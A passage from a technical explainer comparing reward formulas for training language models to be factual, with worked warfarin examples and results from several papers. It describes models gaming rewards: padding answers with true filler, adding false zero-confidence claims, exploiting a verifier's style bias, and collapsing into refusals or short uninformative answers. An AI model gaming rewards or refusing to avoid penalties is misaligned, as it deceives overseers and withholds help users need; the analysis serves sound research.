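Liu and Wang tried six values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. They measured coverage on FactRBench, which supplies a set of reference claims for each question. The best combination of accuracy and coverage came at 0.6. At 1.0 the model became too cautious, because a correct claim adds nothing to the reward at that setting and a wrong one subtracts 1, so the model can't gain by making claims.

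They also tried to train accuracy and confidence together, by adding a term to each claim's reward that is larger when the stated confidence $c_k$ is closer to the truth:

$$r = \sum_{k}\left(z_k + 1 - (z_k - c_k)^2 - \epsilon\right)$$

This reached 83.9% accuracy on FactBench, almost as high as training in stages, but the confidences were poor, with about 95% of them above 0.9. On a standard measure of how well confidences separate true claims from false ones, where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.62 instead of 0.67. Liu and Wang offer two explanations. Correct claims came to outnumber wrong ones, which favours high confidence everywhere. GRPO also compares whole outputs, so differences in their claims outweigh differences in how well they state confidence.

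The combined reward has another problem. If the model states its true chance of being right, $c_k = p$, the expected reward for a claim is $p^2 + 1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.6$ this is positive even at $p = 0$, so there is no longer a threshold below which adding a claim lowers the expected reward. The model gains by adding a claim that is certain to be false, as long as it gives the claim a confidence of zero. The filter would hide such claims from users, but they would still earn reward during training.

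### Credit that shrinks or stops

Another repair gives each further correct claim less credit. Replacing $bS$ with a logarithm gives $r = b\log(1+S) - hW$, and a new claim is then worth stating when

$$p > \frac{h}{h + b\log\frac{S+2}{S+1}}$$

At $b = h = 1$, the first claim is worth adding only if it has at least a 59% chance of being true. The threshold rises to about 85% for the fifth claim and about 95% for the nineteenth. This rise discourages speculative padding, but it also means that the value of a claim once again depends on the rest of the answer. A warning the model is 90% sure of is worth adding to a short answer but not to a long one. A filler claim that is certain to be true still raises the reward at any length. The three answers score 0.94, −2.23 and 1.61, so C ranks first.

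Chen and colleagues paired their logarithmic bonus with precision instead of a penalty for errors. Raising the bonus's weight tenfold in the full reward produced more supported claims but a lower win rate, so the extra facts were evidently not the kind that led the judge to prefer an answer.

A cap stops the credit entirely after $K$ correct claims. F1@K has a cap of this kind, because its coverage term stays at 1 once $S$ reaches $K$. Up to that point the formula simplifies to

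$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

and an extra claim raises the expected score when $p > S/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. The score can't exceed 1, so the model never needs to be more than 50% sure. Once the answer has $K$ correct claims, only precision can still change, and the threshold jumps to roughly the answer's current precision, as under averaging. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the required confidence goes from about 47% to 90% at the $K$th correct claim. Nothing about the reader's needs changes at that claim.

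With a large $K$, the low threshold for adding a claim can encourage a lot of guessing. FactAlign, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, treats an answer as a good example if its F1@K with $K = 100$ is above the model's own average. Amatya and colleagues used it to retrain Gemma-2B, a small model with an initial average score of 0.428. At that score, a claim is worth adding if it has more than about a 21% chance of being true. After three rounds, answers were shorter (593 words instead of 705) but contained more claims per 100 words (10.0 instead of 7.7). The number of unsupported claims had grown faster than the number of supported ones, and the average score had fallen to 0.401.

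The low threshold doesn't always produce this result. Amatya and colleagues also tested the model that FactAlign's developers released, which is larger and was trained partly on general conversation data that the retraining left out. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than its starting model. The incentive to guess may matter more for a weak model because its additional claims are more often wrong.

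The choice of $K$ can also change which answer scores highest. With $K = 4$, C scores 1.00, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.86. With $K = 20$, A scores 0.90, B scores 0.75 and C scores 0.33. Neither value of $K$ comes from the patient's question. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models that sets VeriScore's $K$ moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, which is larger than most of the differences between the training methods they compared. Chen and colleagues call $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead. This avoids the arbitrary target but still counts any true claim as detail.

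Setting $K$ too high for the question rewards padding, while setting it too low stops rewarding coverage before the answer is complete. Even the right $K$ would not identify which claims belong in the answer. Coverage is the share of those claims that the answer includes, so measuring it properly requires a list of them.

### A checklist of expected facts

Li and colleagues at Baidu use such a list. Their checklists for the 14-billion-parameter model contain about 11 facts per question, selected from about 38 supported claims in the base model's own answers. If an answer agrees with $n_c$ of the items, contradicts $n_x$ and misses $n_m$, two parts of the reward are

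$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x+n_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x}$$

The first gives credit for each listed fact and divides by the length of the checklist, so filler can't raise it. The second penalizes getting a listed fact wrong more than leaving it out. A third part, truthfulness, averages the small scoring model's scores for all the answer's claims, listed or not.

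The full reward adds together a weighted sum of these three parts, smaller terms for general quality and format, and a length penalty. The penalty begins at 850 tokens and reaches −1 at 2,048, enough to cancel a perfect score on the three main parts. During training, answers grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, so they mostly avoided the penalty.

Li and colleagues tested different weights on Qwen2.5-14B. Coverage in the table is the VeriScore-style measure, with $K = 32$ for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact. The win rate is against the untrained model.

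| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki coverage | LongWiki precision | LongFact coverage | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8 |

Training with the checklist alone lowered precision slightly, since false claims about things not on the list were not penalized. Training with truthfulness alone, which is an average, raised precision sharply but cut coverage on LongWiki by almost half, as expected from averaging. The combination in the third row improved every measure over the untrained model.

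It is harder to tell how much the checklist adds to a simple count of claims. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason and rewarded FActScore plus the number of claims. This reached an F1@K of 0.610 on LongWiki and 0.685 on LongFact, compared with 0.651 and 0.692 for the checklist method. On Factory, a harder set of questions, the simple count did slightly better. But F1@K gives credit for any supported claim, so it doesn't measure whether a model chose the right ones. Win rates are more informative here, and the checklist method had higher ones on both sets where Li and colleagues measured them, with 79.3% against 70.3% on LongFact and 66.5% against 61.5% on Factory.

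Suppose the checklist for the patient on warfarin has four items: rest the ankle, ice it, know when to see a doctor, and avoid ibuprofen. Answer A covers three and contradicts the fourth, B covers all four, and C covers two and misses two. With weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, and with each answer's precision used as its truthfulness score, B and C both score 0.875 and A scores 0.825.

If the base model never gave the ibuprofen warning, the checklist would lack that item, and A would score 0.95, C about 0.92 and B still 0.875. The dangerous answer, A, would move from last place to first, and B, which includes the warning, would come last. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete and suggest extending the checklist with facts from human annotators. In medicine, that would mean asking a clinician, before training begins, which warnings a patient on warfarin needs.

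## Weakest-link rules: letting the worst claim set the score

Averages and sums let correct claims offset a wrong one. A weakest-link rule prevents this by letting the worst claim set the score of the whole answer. If an answer tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, adding true sentences about ankles can't make up for that error.

### The minimum, the product and the all-or-nothing reward

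Suppose the verifier gives each of an answer's $n$ claims a verdict $v_i$ between 0 (certainly wrong) and 1 (certainly right). The minimum and the product are

$$r_{\min} = \min(v_1,\dots,v_n), \qquad r_{\text{prod}} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_n$$

The *all-or-nothing reward* is 1 if the verifier finds no error in the answer and 0 if it finds any. With plain yes-or-no verdicts, all three rules score A and B at 0 and C at 1. The group's average is 0.33, so training makes C more likely (+0.67) and A and B less likely (−0.33 each).

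Unless a designer applies the rule only to serious errors, it gives A, with its dangerous error, the same score as B, with its trivial ones. It also doesn't reward the most important correction if a smaller error remains. If the model removed the false reassurance about ibuprofen from A but kept the wrong year for warfarin, A would still score 0. A single false alarm from the verifier also reduces a flawless answer to 0. When every answer in a group scores 0, the model learns nothing from that group, which *SEVA* (2026) calls advantage collapse.

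The minimum and the product differ when verdicts are graded rather than binary. An answer with 20 claims at 0.95 each has a minimum of 0.95 but a product of 0.36. A second error doesn't lower the minimum if it is no worse than the first, but every imperfect claim lowers the product. The product ranks answers the same way as its logarithm, which is the sum of the terms $\log v_i$. None of these terms is above zero, so doubtful claims lower the sum and good claims never raise it. The product also depends on how the extractor splits sentences. A sentence that scores 0.95 as one claim contributes only 0.86 if the extractor splits it into three claims at 0.95 each, whereas the minimum stays at 0.95.

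### Between the average and the minimum

Softer rules give the worst claims extra weight without ignoring the others. One family is the *power mean*,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean of the claim scores is the ordinary average at $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, is the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the minimum as $p$ falls further. The geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores, and taking the root removes the product's bias against long answers.

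A *soft minimum* is a weighted average in which a claim with verdict $v_i$ gets weight proportional to $e^{-v_i/T}$, so low verdicts count for more. It approaches the minimum as $T$ shrinks and the ordinary average as $T$ grows. Another option is to average only the worst tenth of the claims. In finance, the same measure applied to losses is called *expected shortfall*.

The table compares two answers with 20 claims each. One is excellent apart from a single claim that is probably false, and in the other every claim is slightly doubtful.

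| Rule | 19 claims at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 20 claims at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Soft minimum ($T = 0.2$) | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The answer with the bad claim ranks first under the average, almost level with the other answer under the geometric mean, and second under the other rules. But the softer rules also let good claims partly compensate for a bad one. If the model adds 20 more claims at 0.95 to the answer with the bad claim, the minimum stays at 0.10, but the harmonic mean rises from 0.67 to 0.78. The average of the worst tenth rises from 0.53 to 0.74, because a tenth of the answer is now four claims instead of two.

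Softening the minimum does little when verdicts are only 0 or 1. For any positive $p$, the power mean is then a power of precision, so it ranks answers as precision does. When $p$ is zero or below, one false claim makes the power mean 0, which is the same as the all-or-nothing reward. The soft minimum also ranks answers by precision. The average of the worst tenth is 0 once a tenth of the claims are wrong, so A and B both score 0. Grading claims by the verifier's confidence might not help either, since the verifier could be equally sure of all seven errors in A and B. The grades would have to reflect harm to put B above A.

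Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a soft minimum to train language models on maths problems, with a separate model scoring each step of the reasoning. When they added up the scores instead, training collapsed almost at once. In one example, the planning steps earned good scores and the solution steps contained mistakes, so training encouraged planning without solving. A sum can also grow with the number of steps, while a soft minimum stays within the range of a single step's score. With the soft minimum, the models needed about 30% as many training steps to match models trained on final answers.

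This is good evidence against summing step scores, but it applies less well to factual answers. One wrong step in a calculation usually ruins the result, whereas a wrong year in an answer about a sprained ankle doesn't make the advice on ice and rest any worse. Cheng and colleagues also varied the credit by step, so steps after the worst one weren't penalized for it, while basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

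### Every added claim is a risk

An answer is *clean* if the verifier finds no error in it. If each claim is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, an answer with $n$ claims is clean with probability $p^n$. At 95% accuracy per claim, that probability is 81% for four claims, 60% for ten and 21% for thirty. To have an even chance of a clean 30-claim answer, the model would need about 97.7% accuracy per claim.

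Now suppose the rest of the answer is clean with probability $Q$, and the model considers adding a claim that is correct with probability $p$. The expected reward changes by

$$Qp - Q = -Q(1-p)$$

which is never positive. Real errors tend to occur together, because a model that knows little about a subject gets many things wrong about it, and this makes long answers clean more often than the independent calculation suggests. It doesn't change the direction of the effect, since an answer can't become clean by gaining a claim.

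Adding a claim raises the expected average score if the model is more confident in it than in the rest of the answer, and raises the expected sum if the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding a claim can never raise the reward. A model that is 90% sure about the danger of ibuprofen always lowers its expected reward by mentioning it, while answering "I don't know" earns the full reward of 1 because it contains no errors.

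The loss is also largest where caution is least needed. Adding the 90%-sure warning lowers the expected score by 0.096 in a careful answer with a 96% chance of being error-free, but by only 0.021 in the 30-claim answer, which probably contains an error already. A model that writes long, unreliable answers therefore has little reason to leave out one more doubtful claim, although it would gain a lot by leaving out most of them.

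### What can hold the length up

Since the reward never favours saying more, the pressure to do so has to come from something else, possibly the KL penalty. In the idealised formula from the first section, training multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Every clean answer has $r = 1$, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two clean answers stays the same as in the reference model. If a clean 30-claim answer was more probable than a clean refusal in the reference model, it still is in the trained model.

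Answers get shorter even in this ideal case, though not drastically. Suppose the reference model writes ten-claim and thirty-claim answers equally often, with 95% accuracy per claim. If training left only the answers with no false claims, 74% of them would have ten claims, and the average length would fall from 20 claims to about 15. Refusals would increase mainly on hard questions. If the reference model refuses 1% of the time, refusals would rise to about 2% when 40% of its other answers have no false claims, and to 91% when only one in a thousand does.

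A real model can't pick out its clean answers so precisely, because it can't identify exactly which of its claims are false. But it can reduce the risk by writing less. Going from thirty claims to four raises the chance of a clean answer from 21% to 81%, a gain of 0.60. If the reference model had only a one-in-a-million chance of writing that short answer, the penalty for always writing it would be $\beta \ln(10^6)$, which is 0.014 at $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.041 at $\beta = 0.003$. A penalty that small can settle a choice between equally safe answers, but it does little to stop a model from learning to write short answers because they are safer.

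The alternative is to give separate credit for coverage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward with versions that included this credit in *From Refuse to Richness*. A language model judge labelled every sentence of an answer, and the all-or-nothing reward was 1 only if no factual sentence was unsupported or contradicted. To measure coverage, they had language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies the documents an answer should rely on, averaged over two judges.

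| Reward | Clean answers (%) | Checklist coverage (%) | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 44 | 60 | 9.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 81 | 43 | 4.6 |
| Half all-or-nothing, half coverage | 61 | 72 | 13.8 |
| Coverage only | 25 | 85 | 28.4 |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of clean answers but halved the answers' factual content. It also lowered the model's win rate on creative writing from 21% to 11%. Wang and colleagues report that coverage across all four factual benchmarks fell from 46% to 33%. Most of that drop comes from biographies written without documents, where coverage fell sharply under every reward, even the one for coverage alone, so the all-or-nothing rule can't be the main cause there.

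Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In early runs with the all-or-nothing reward, its answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so they had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge. Even with this penalty, coverage over the four benchmarks fell from 36% to either 16% or 22% (the paper's main table and its appendix disagree), while clean answers rose from 21% to about 50%. Splitting the reward equally between the two goals kept clean answers at 50% and raised coverage to 46%. Rewarding coverage barely reduced this model's accuracy, but it eliminated about half of Qwen3-4B's gain in clean answers.

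If the checklist has ten required points, each one adds 0.04 to the combined reward. When the rest of the answer has a 60% chance of being clean, adding a claim that covers a required point raises the expected reward if the model is more than 87% sure of the claim. A warning about ibuprofen that the model is 90% sure of is therefore worth including if it is on the checklist, while a filler claim still earns nothing.

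### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen team at Meta) reports the most favourable results for an all-or-nothing reward. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives no separate credit for coverage and relies on the KL penalty to keep answers informative.

They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those that called for checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google in advance with the response in the dataset and saved at most ten web pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages from those pages that are most relevant to each new answer. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside the passages and returns 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because it doesn't split the answer into claims, this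 is two to four times as fast as checking with VeriScore.

Under its lenient instructions, the verifier doesn't count an omission as an error, and it accepts statements that the passages don't mention. In the warfarin example, answer C scores 1. A false reassurance about ibuprofen leads to a 0 only if one of the eight passages contradicts it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared Binary RAR with other rewards, including the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported and a language model's rating of overall quality. The long-form hallucination rate below is the average share of incorrect claims in answers about people and other real-world entities. The short-form rate is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to answer "I don't know". AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to rate the trained model's answers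 to general requests.

| Qwen3-8B trained with | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

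On long answers, Binary RAR is only slightly ahead of the VeriScore reward in accuracy. The whole lead comes from biographies (45.8% against 51.7%, where lower is better), and the two are about level on other entities (29.2% and 29.5%). They differ more on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore reward lowered the score by more than 12 points and Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. For Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR was more clearly ahead in accuracy (37.7% against 46.9%), and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

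Biographies got much shorter, as the derivation predicts. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, it would have lost about five correct ones, so it must have been fairly good at picking out doubtful claims. It also helped that most claims in the original biographies were wrong, which left many to remove.

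The short questions show the same selection. After training, the model declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about entities of varying popularity, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the instructions required an answer, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, so refusing every question would earn the maximum reward. KnowRL rewards a correct answer more than a refusal, yet four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues still ended in near-total refusal. Binary RAR depended on the KL penalty and on when training stopped to avoid the same outcome.

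When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the penalty with $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers that rarely contradicted anything, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. With $\beta = 0.003$, it stayed informative, so a threefold difference in $\beta$ separated the two outcomes. It is unclear how this fits the main experiment, for which they list 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. The safe value may differ between the models.

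As further protection, the researchers planned to stop a run early if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. Most runs lasted about 2,000 steps, but they stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000, when its AlpacaEval score was already down by 23%. More training might have lowered its hallucination rate further.

### Did the aggregation rule make the difference?

Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward differ in more than the aggregation rule, so comparing them doesn't establish that an all-or-nothing reward works better than an average. The VeriScore reward splits the answer into claims and credits only those with support, while Binary RAR is based on the answer as a whole and penalizes only contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three intermediate rewards, which fit into a grid with the two main ones.

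| | Score on a scale | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on each claim | VeriScore reward; share of claims not contradicted | 1 if at least half the claims have support |
| Verdict on the whole answer | Rating from 0 to 10 | Binary RAR |

All three intermediate rewards did worse than Binary RAR on the trade-off between accuracy and usefulness. When the reward was the share of claims not contradicted, the model wrote correct statements that were less relevant. This suggests that penalizing only contradictions doesn't prevent filler when the reward is an average.

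The 0-to-10 rating is the closest comparison to the yes-or-no verdict, because the same language model reads the whole answer in both cases. Training on the rating led the policy to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. This supports using a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating. However, the rating measured the verifier's confidence that the answer contained no error, not an average over claims, so the result doesn't show what happens when correct claims can offset wrong ones.

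Thresholding VeriScore at one half does not test all-or-nothing scoring with claim-level verdicts, because supported claims can still offset unsupported ones. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 20 fails, but the model can make it pass by adding two true filler claims. This reward shows that turning a score into a yes or no is not enough, but it leaves open whether forbidding every error would have worked.

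The missing experiment would keep VeriScore's extraction and verdicts but give a reward of 1 only when every claim passes. Wang and colleagues come closest with their sentence-level verdicts, and their models became much less informative. Their judge failed an answer for any unsupported sentence, whereas Binary RAR accepts unsupported statements if nothing contradicts them. More claims pass under Binary RAR's standard, so adding a claim is less risky and there is less pressure to shorten answers. This leniency may explain some of Binary RAR's success in keeping answers useful.

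The baseline may also have been weak. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as the percentage of correct claims and mention no relevance term. The Meta team had already found that rewarding precision alone led to poor win rates, and that adding a relevance term fixed the problem. The large drop on AlpacaEval could have the same cause.

### A second comparison of the two rewards

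*Only Say What You Know* provides a check on this, because it includes both rewards as baselines and its version of the VeriScore reward has terms for detail and relevance. The table gives averages over five question sets, in percentage points.

| Model | F1@K, untrained | F1@K, VeriScore reward | F1@K, Binary RAR | Precision, untrained | Precision, VeriScore reward | Precision, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
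| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

The two rewards are never more than 0.7 points apart in F1@K, and neither is consistently ahead. Binary RAR has noticeably higher precision only for Qwen3-8B, mostly because of Factory, the set of especially hard questions. On Factory, precision rose from 62.0 to 67.6 and the VeriScore-style measure of coverage fell from 82.7 to 73.1, the tradeoff a weakest-link rule should produce.

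For the two Llama models, nearly all the improvement in F1@K came from coverage, which rose by 10 to 13 points under both rewards. Binary RAR seems unlikely to have caused this rise, since it gives no credit for additional facts. An initial round of fine-tuning that taught the Llama models to reason before answering may explain it.

The large gain in accuracy did not reappear. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues had cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the rerun, the same model's precision on biographies was 30.7% before training with Binary RAR and 29.6% after. Comparing scores across the two papers is risky because they measured accuracy differently. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source of evidence or the language model judge moved scores more than any of the five training methods they reproduced, which did not include Binary RAR. But measurement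 differences alone seem unlikely to turn a 30-point improvement into a slight decline, so the training itself probably differed in some important way.

Both papers also tested a competitor's reward as a baseline for their own method, so there was less reason to tune it. The near-tie in the rerun could mean that a relevance term removes most of the VeriScore reward's disadvantage, or equally that neither reward had much effect in that setup.

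## Severity weights: charging more for errors that could do more harm

The averages, sums and weakest-link rules charge as much for the wrong year as for telling a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. *Severity* is how much harm a wrong or missing claim could do if the reader relied on the answer. A severity-weighted sum gives each wrong claim its own charge:

$$r = S - \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} h_i$$

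Here $S$ is the number of correct claims, each worth 1, and $h_i$ is the penalty for wrong claim $i$. Suppose a trivial error subtracts 1 and a severe one subtracts 24, a ratio from the medical benchmark NOHARM. Answer A then scores 18 − 1 − 24 = −7, B scores 15 − 5 = 10 and C scores 4. The group's average is about 2.3, so training makes B more likely (+7.7), C slightly more likely (+1.7) and A much less likely (−9.3). B does not rank first under any of the plain averages, sums or minimums.

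This is still a sum, so correct claims can make up for a severe error. If the model added 18 true sentences about ankles to A, A's score would rise to 11 and overtake B's. A gate, which sets the score to a floor whenever the answer contains a critical error, would prevent this.

### Charging for the missing warning

C loses no points for leaving out the ibuprofen warning, because the formula scores only what an answer states. If this omission carried the same penalty as a severe error, C's score would fall from 4 to −20. But A also omits the warning. Should it be penalized twice, once for the false claim and once for the missing warning?

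| | False claims only | Missing warning also charged, A pays once | Missing warning also charged, A pays twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −7 | −7 | −31 |
| Answer B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Answer C | 4 | −20 | −20 |

If A is penalized only once, deleting the false reassurance and saying nothing about ibuprofen leaves its score at −7, because the model avoids the penalty of 24 for the falsehood but incurs the same penalty for omitting the warning. Training then doesn't favor silence over a dangerous falsehood. With both penalties, deleting the reassurance raises the score from −31 to −7, and replacing it with the warning raises it to 18.

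The objection to penalizing the answer twice is that there is only one patient and one possible bleed. Comparing what patients do after each version of the answer would be more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients take ibuprofen after a warning, 50% after an answer that doesn't mention the drug, and 90% after a false reassurance. Compared with the warning, silence leads 45 more patients in every hundred to take the drug, and the reassurance leads 85 more. If the penalty for the reassurance is 24 points, the penalty for silence should be about 13. Deleting the false claim then raises the model's reward by about 11 points, and the rule doesn't count any harm twice.

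Even with these penalties, A scores −7 and C scores about −9, although A would hurt more patients. A scores higher because it makes 14 more correct claims. For C to rank higher, the penalty for a severe error would have to be above about 28, with the penalty for silence rising in proportion.

### The charge determines how sure the model must be

When the reward is a sum over claims, stating a claim raises the expected reward only if the model's confidence in it is above $h/(h+b)$, where $b$ is the credit for a correct claim and $h$ is the charge for a wrong one. With $b = 1$, the threshold is 89% for a charge of 8 and 96% for a charge of 24.

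This gives the weights a practical meaning. If a true claim does the reader $b$ units of good and a false one does $h$ units of harm, then $h/(h+b)$ is the confidence at which the expected good equals the expected harm. A penalty that is too low encourages reckless claims, and one that is too high leads the model to withhold claims that would help on balance.

The harm from an error depends on what the claim says, not just on its topic. If "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" is wrong, the patient could bleed, whereas an error in "avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin" would only make the patient choose another painkiller unnecessarily. With penalties of 24 and 1, the model needs to be 96% sure before giving the reassurance but only 50% sure before giving the warning. A model that is 90% sure of the danger would warn the patient. If every error about drug interactions had a penalty of 24,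 the same model would leave the warning out.

A charge for omissions makes the model more willing to speak. Let $p$ be the chance that a warning is correct, $h$ the charge for giving it if it is wrong, and $m$ the charge for leaving it out if it is right. Stating the warning has an expected value of $p - (1-p)h$, and leaving it out has an expected value of $-pm$. The model should state it when

$$p > \frac{h}{h+1+m}$$

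With $h = 1$ and $m = 24$, the threshold is about 4%. That may be sensible for one serious danger, but a model that applied it to every conceivable danger would fill its answers with warnings, and readers might start to ignore them. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites research which found that clinicians override more than 90% of the drug-interaction alerts they receive. If the charge is 24 for both a wrong claim and a missing one, the threshold is 49%, about the same as for a plain sum with equal credit and charge.

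### Harm scales and expected harm

Medicine already has scales for grading harm, mostly developed for reporting errors in hospitals and pharmacies. The World Health Organization (WHO) scale has tiers such as mild, moderate, severe and death. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has its own categories, and NCC-MERP, a US council, publishes another set for medication errors. Doshi draws on both US systems for a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means the patient could need medical treatment and 5 means following the advice could be life-threatening.

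A severity scale ranks harms, but anyone combining them into one training reward must also decide how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. An evaluation can avoid that decision by reporting each tier separately, as Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) did in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave language models cases accompanied by bad advice from a simulated clinician, and expert clinicians had assigned each harmful recommendation to a WHO tier. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful recommendations, 48.5% of the moderately harmful ones, 37.7% of the severely harmful ones and 25.9% of the potentially fatal ones.

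The most principled way to set the weights is by *expected harm*, the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. That probability depends on how likely a reader is to follow the advice and how likely the advice is to cause injury. A weight based only on the worst possible outcome would treat a one-in-a-million risk of death the same as a one-in-ten risk. The probabilities are often unknown, so researchers usually ask experts to rate severity and then choose the weights themselves.

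### How NOHARM measures harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) developed the most thorough version of this approach in *First, do NOHARM*. They selected 100 electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice about a patient. They chose ten from each of ten specialties and altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients. The benchmark also includes ten variations of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Physicians confirmed that the variations didn't change the right advice.

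For each case, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations. A physician merged duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions, leaving 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three board-certified physicians, including at least two specialists, then independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the answer gets it wrong |
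|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should do this | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No harm tier |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Mild, moderate or severe harm from recommending it |

The scale combines the established RAND/UCLA method for rating whether a treatment is appropriate with WHO definitions of harm. It therefore covers both omissions and harmful recommendations in a single rating, which a verifier that checks only stated claims can't do.

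To score an answer, a language model finds the actions it recommends and matches them to the list, and a second pass checks the matches. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision is the weighted share of the matched recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes. Partly covered actions get half credit, and uncertain ones get one-third weight. The final score is an F1, which combines precision and recall with the same formula as VeriScore.

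Suppose the list for the patient on warfarin had ratings of 9 for avoiding ibuprofen, 8 for knowing when to see a doctor, 7 each for resting and icing the ankle, and 1 for taking ibuprofen. Answer A recommends rest, ice, the right time to see a doctor, and ibuprofen. Its precision and recall are both 10/34 = 0.29, so its F1 is 0.29. B scores 1.00 because its small factual errors are not actions and so don't count. C has perfect precision but a recall of only 2/34 = 0.06, for an F1 of 0.11.

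Without weights, A would score 0.75 and C 0.67, so the weights greatly increase B's lead. But A, the dangerous answer, still scores higher than C, the incomplete one, even though A's mistake lowers both its precision and its recall.

### Most severe errors were omissions

Wu and colleagues evaluated 20 general language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

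A reward that penalizes only false claims would therefore miss most of what NOHARM counts as severe harm. It would also score an empty answer 0, higher than answer A's −7, whereas NOHARM would penalize the empty answer for every appropriate action it left out.

The 80% figure depends on what a reader expects from the answer. NOHARM requires a complete consultation, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. Wu and colleagues say that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so it probably didn't misread many answers. It is harder to know whether each omission would have hurt a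 patient, because the doctor might have thought of the missing action anyway.

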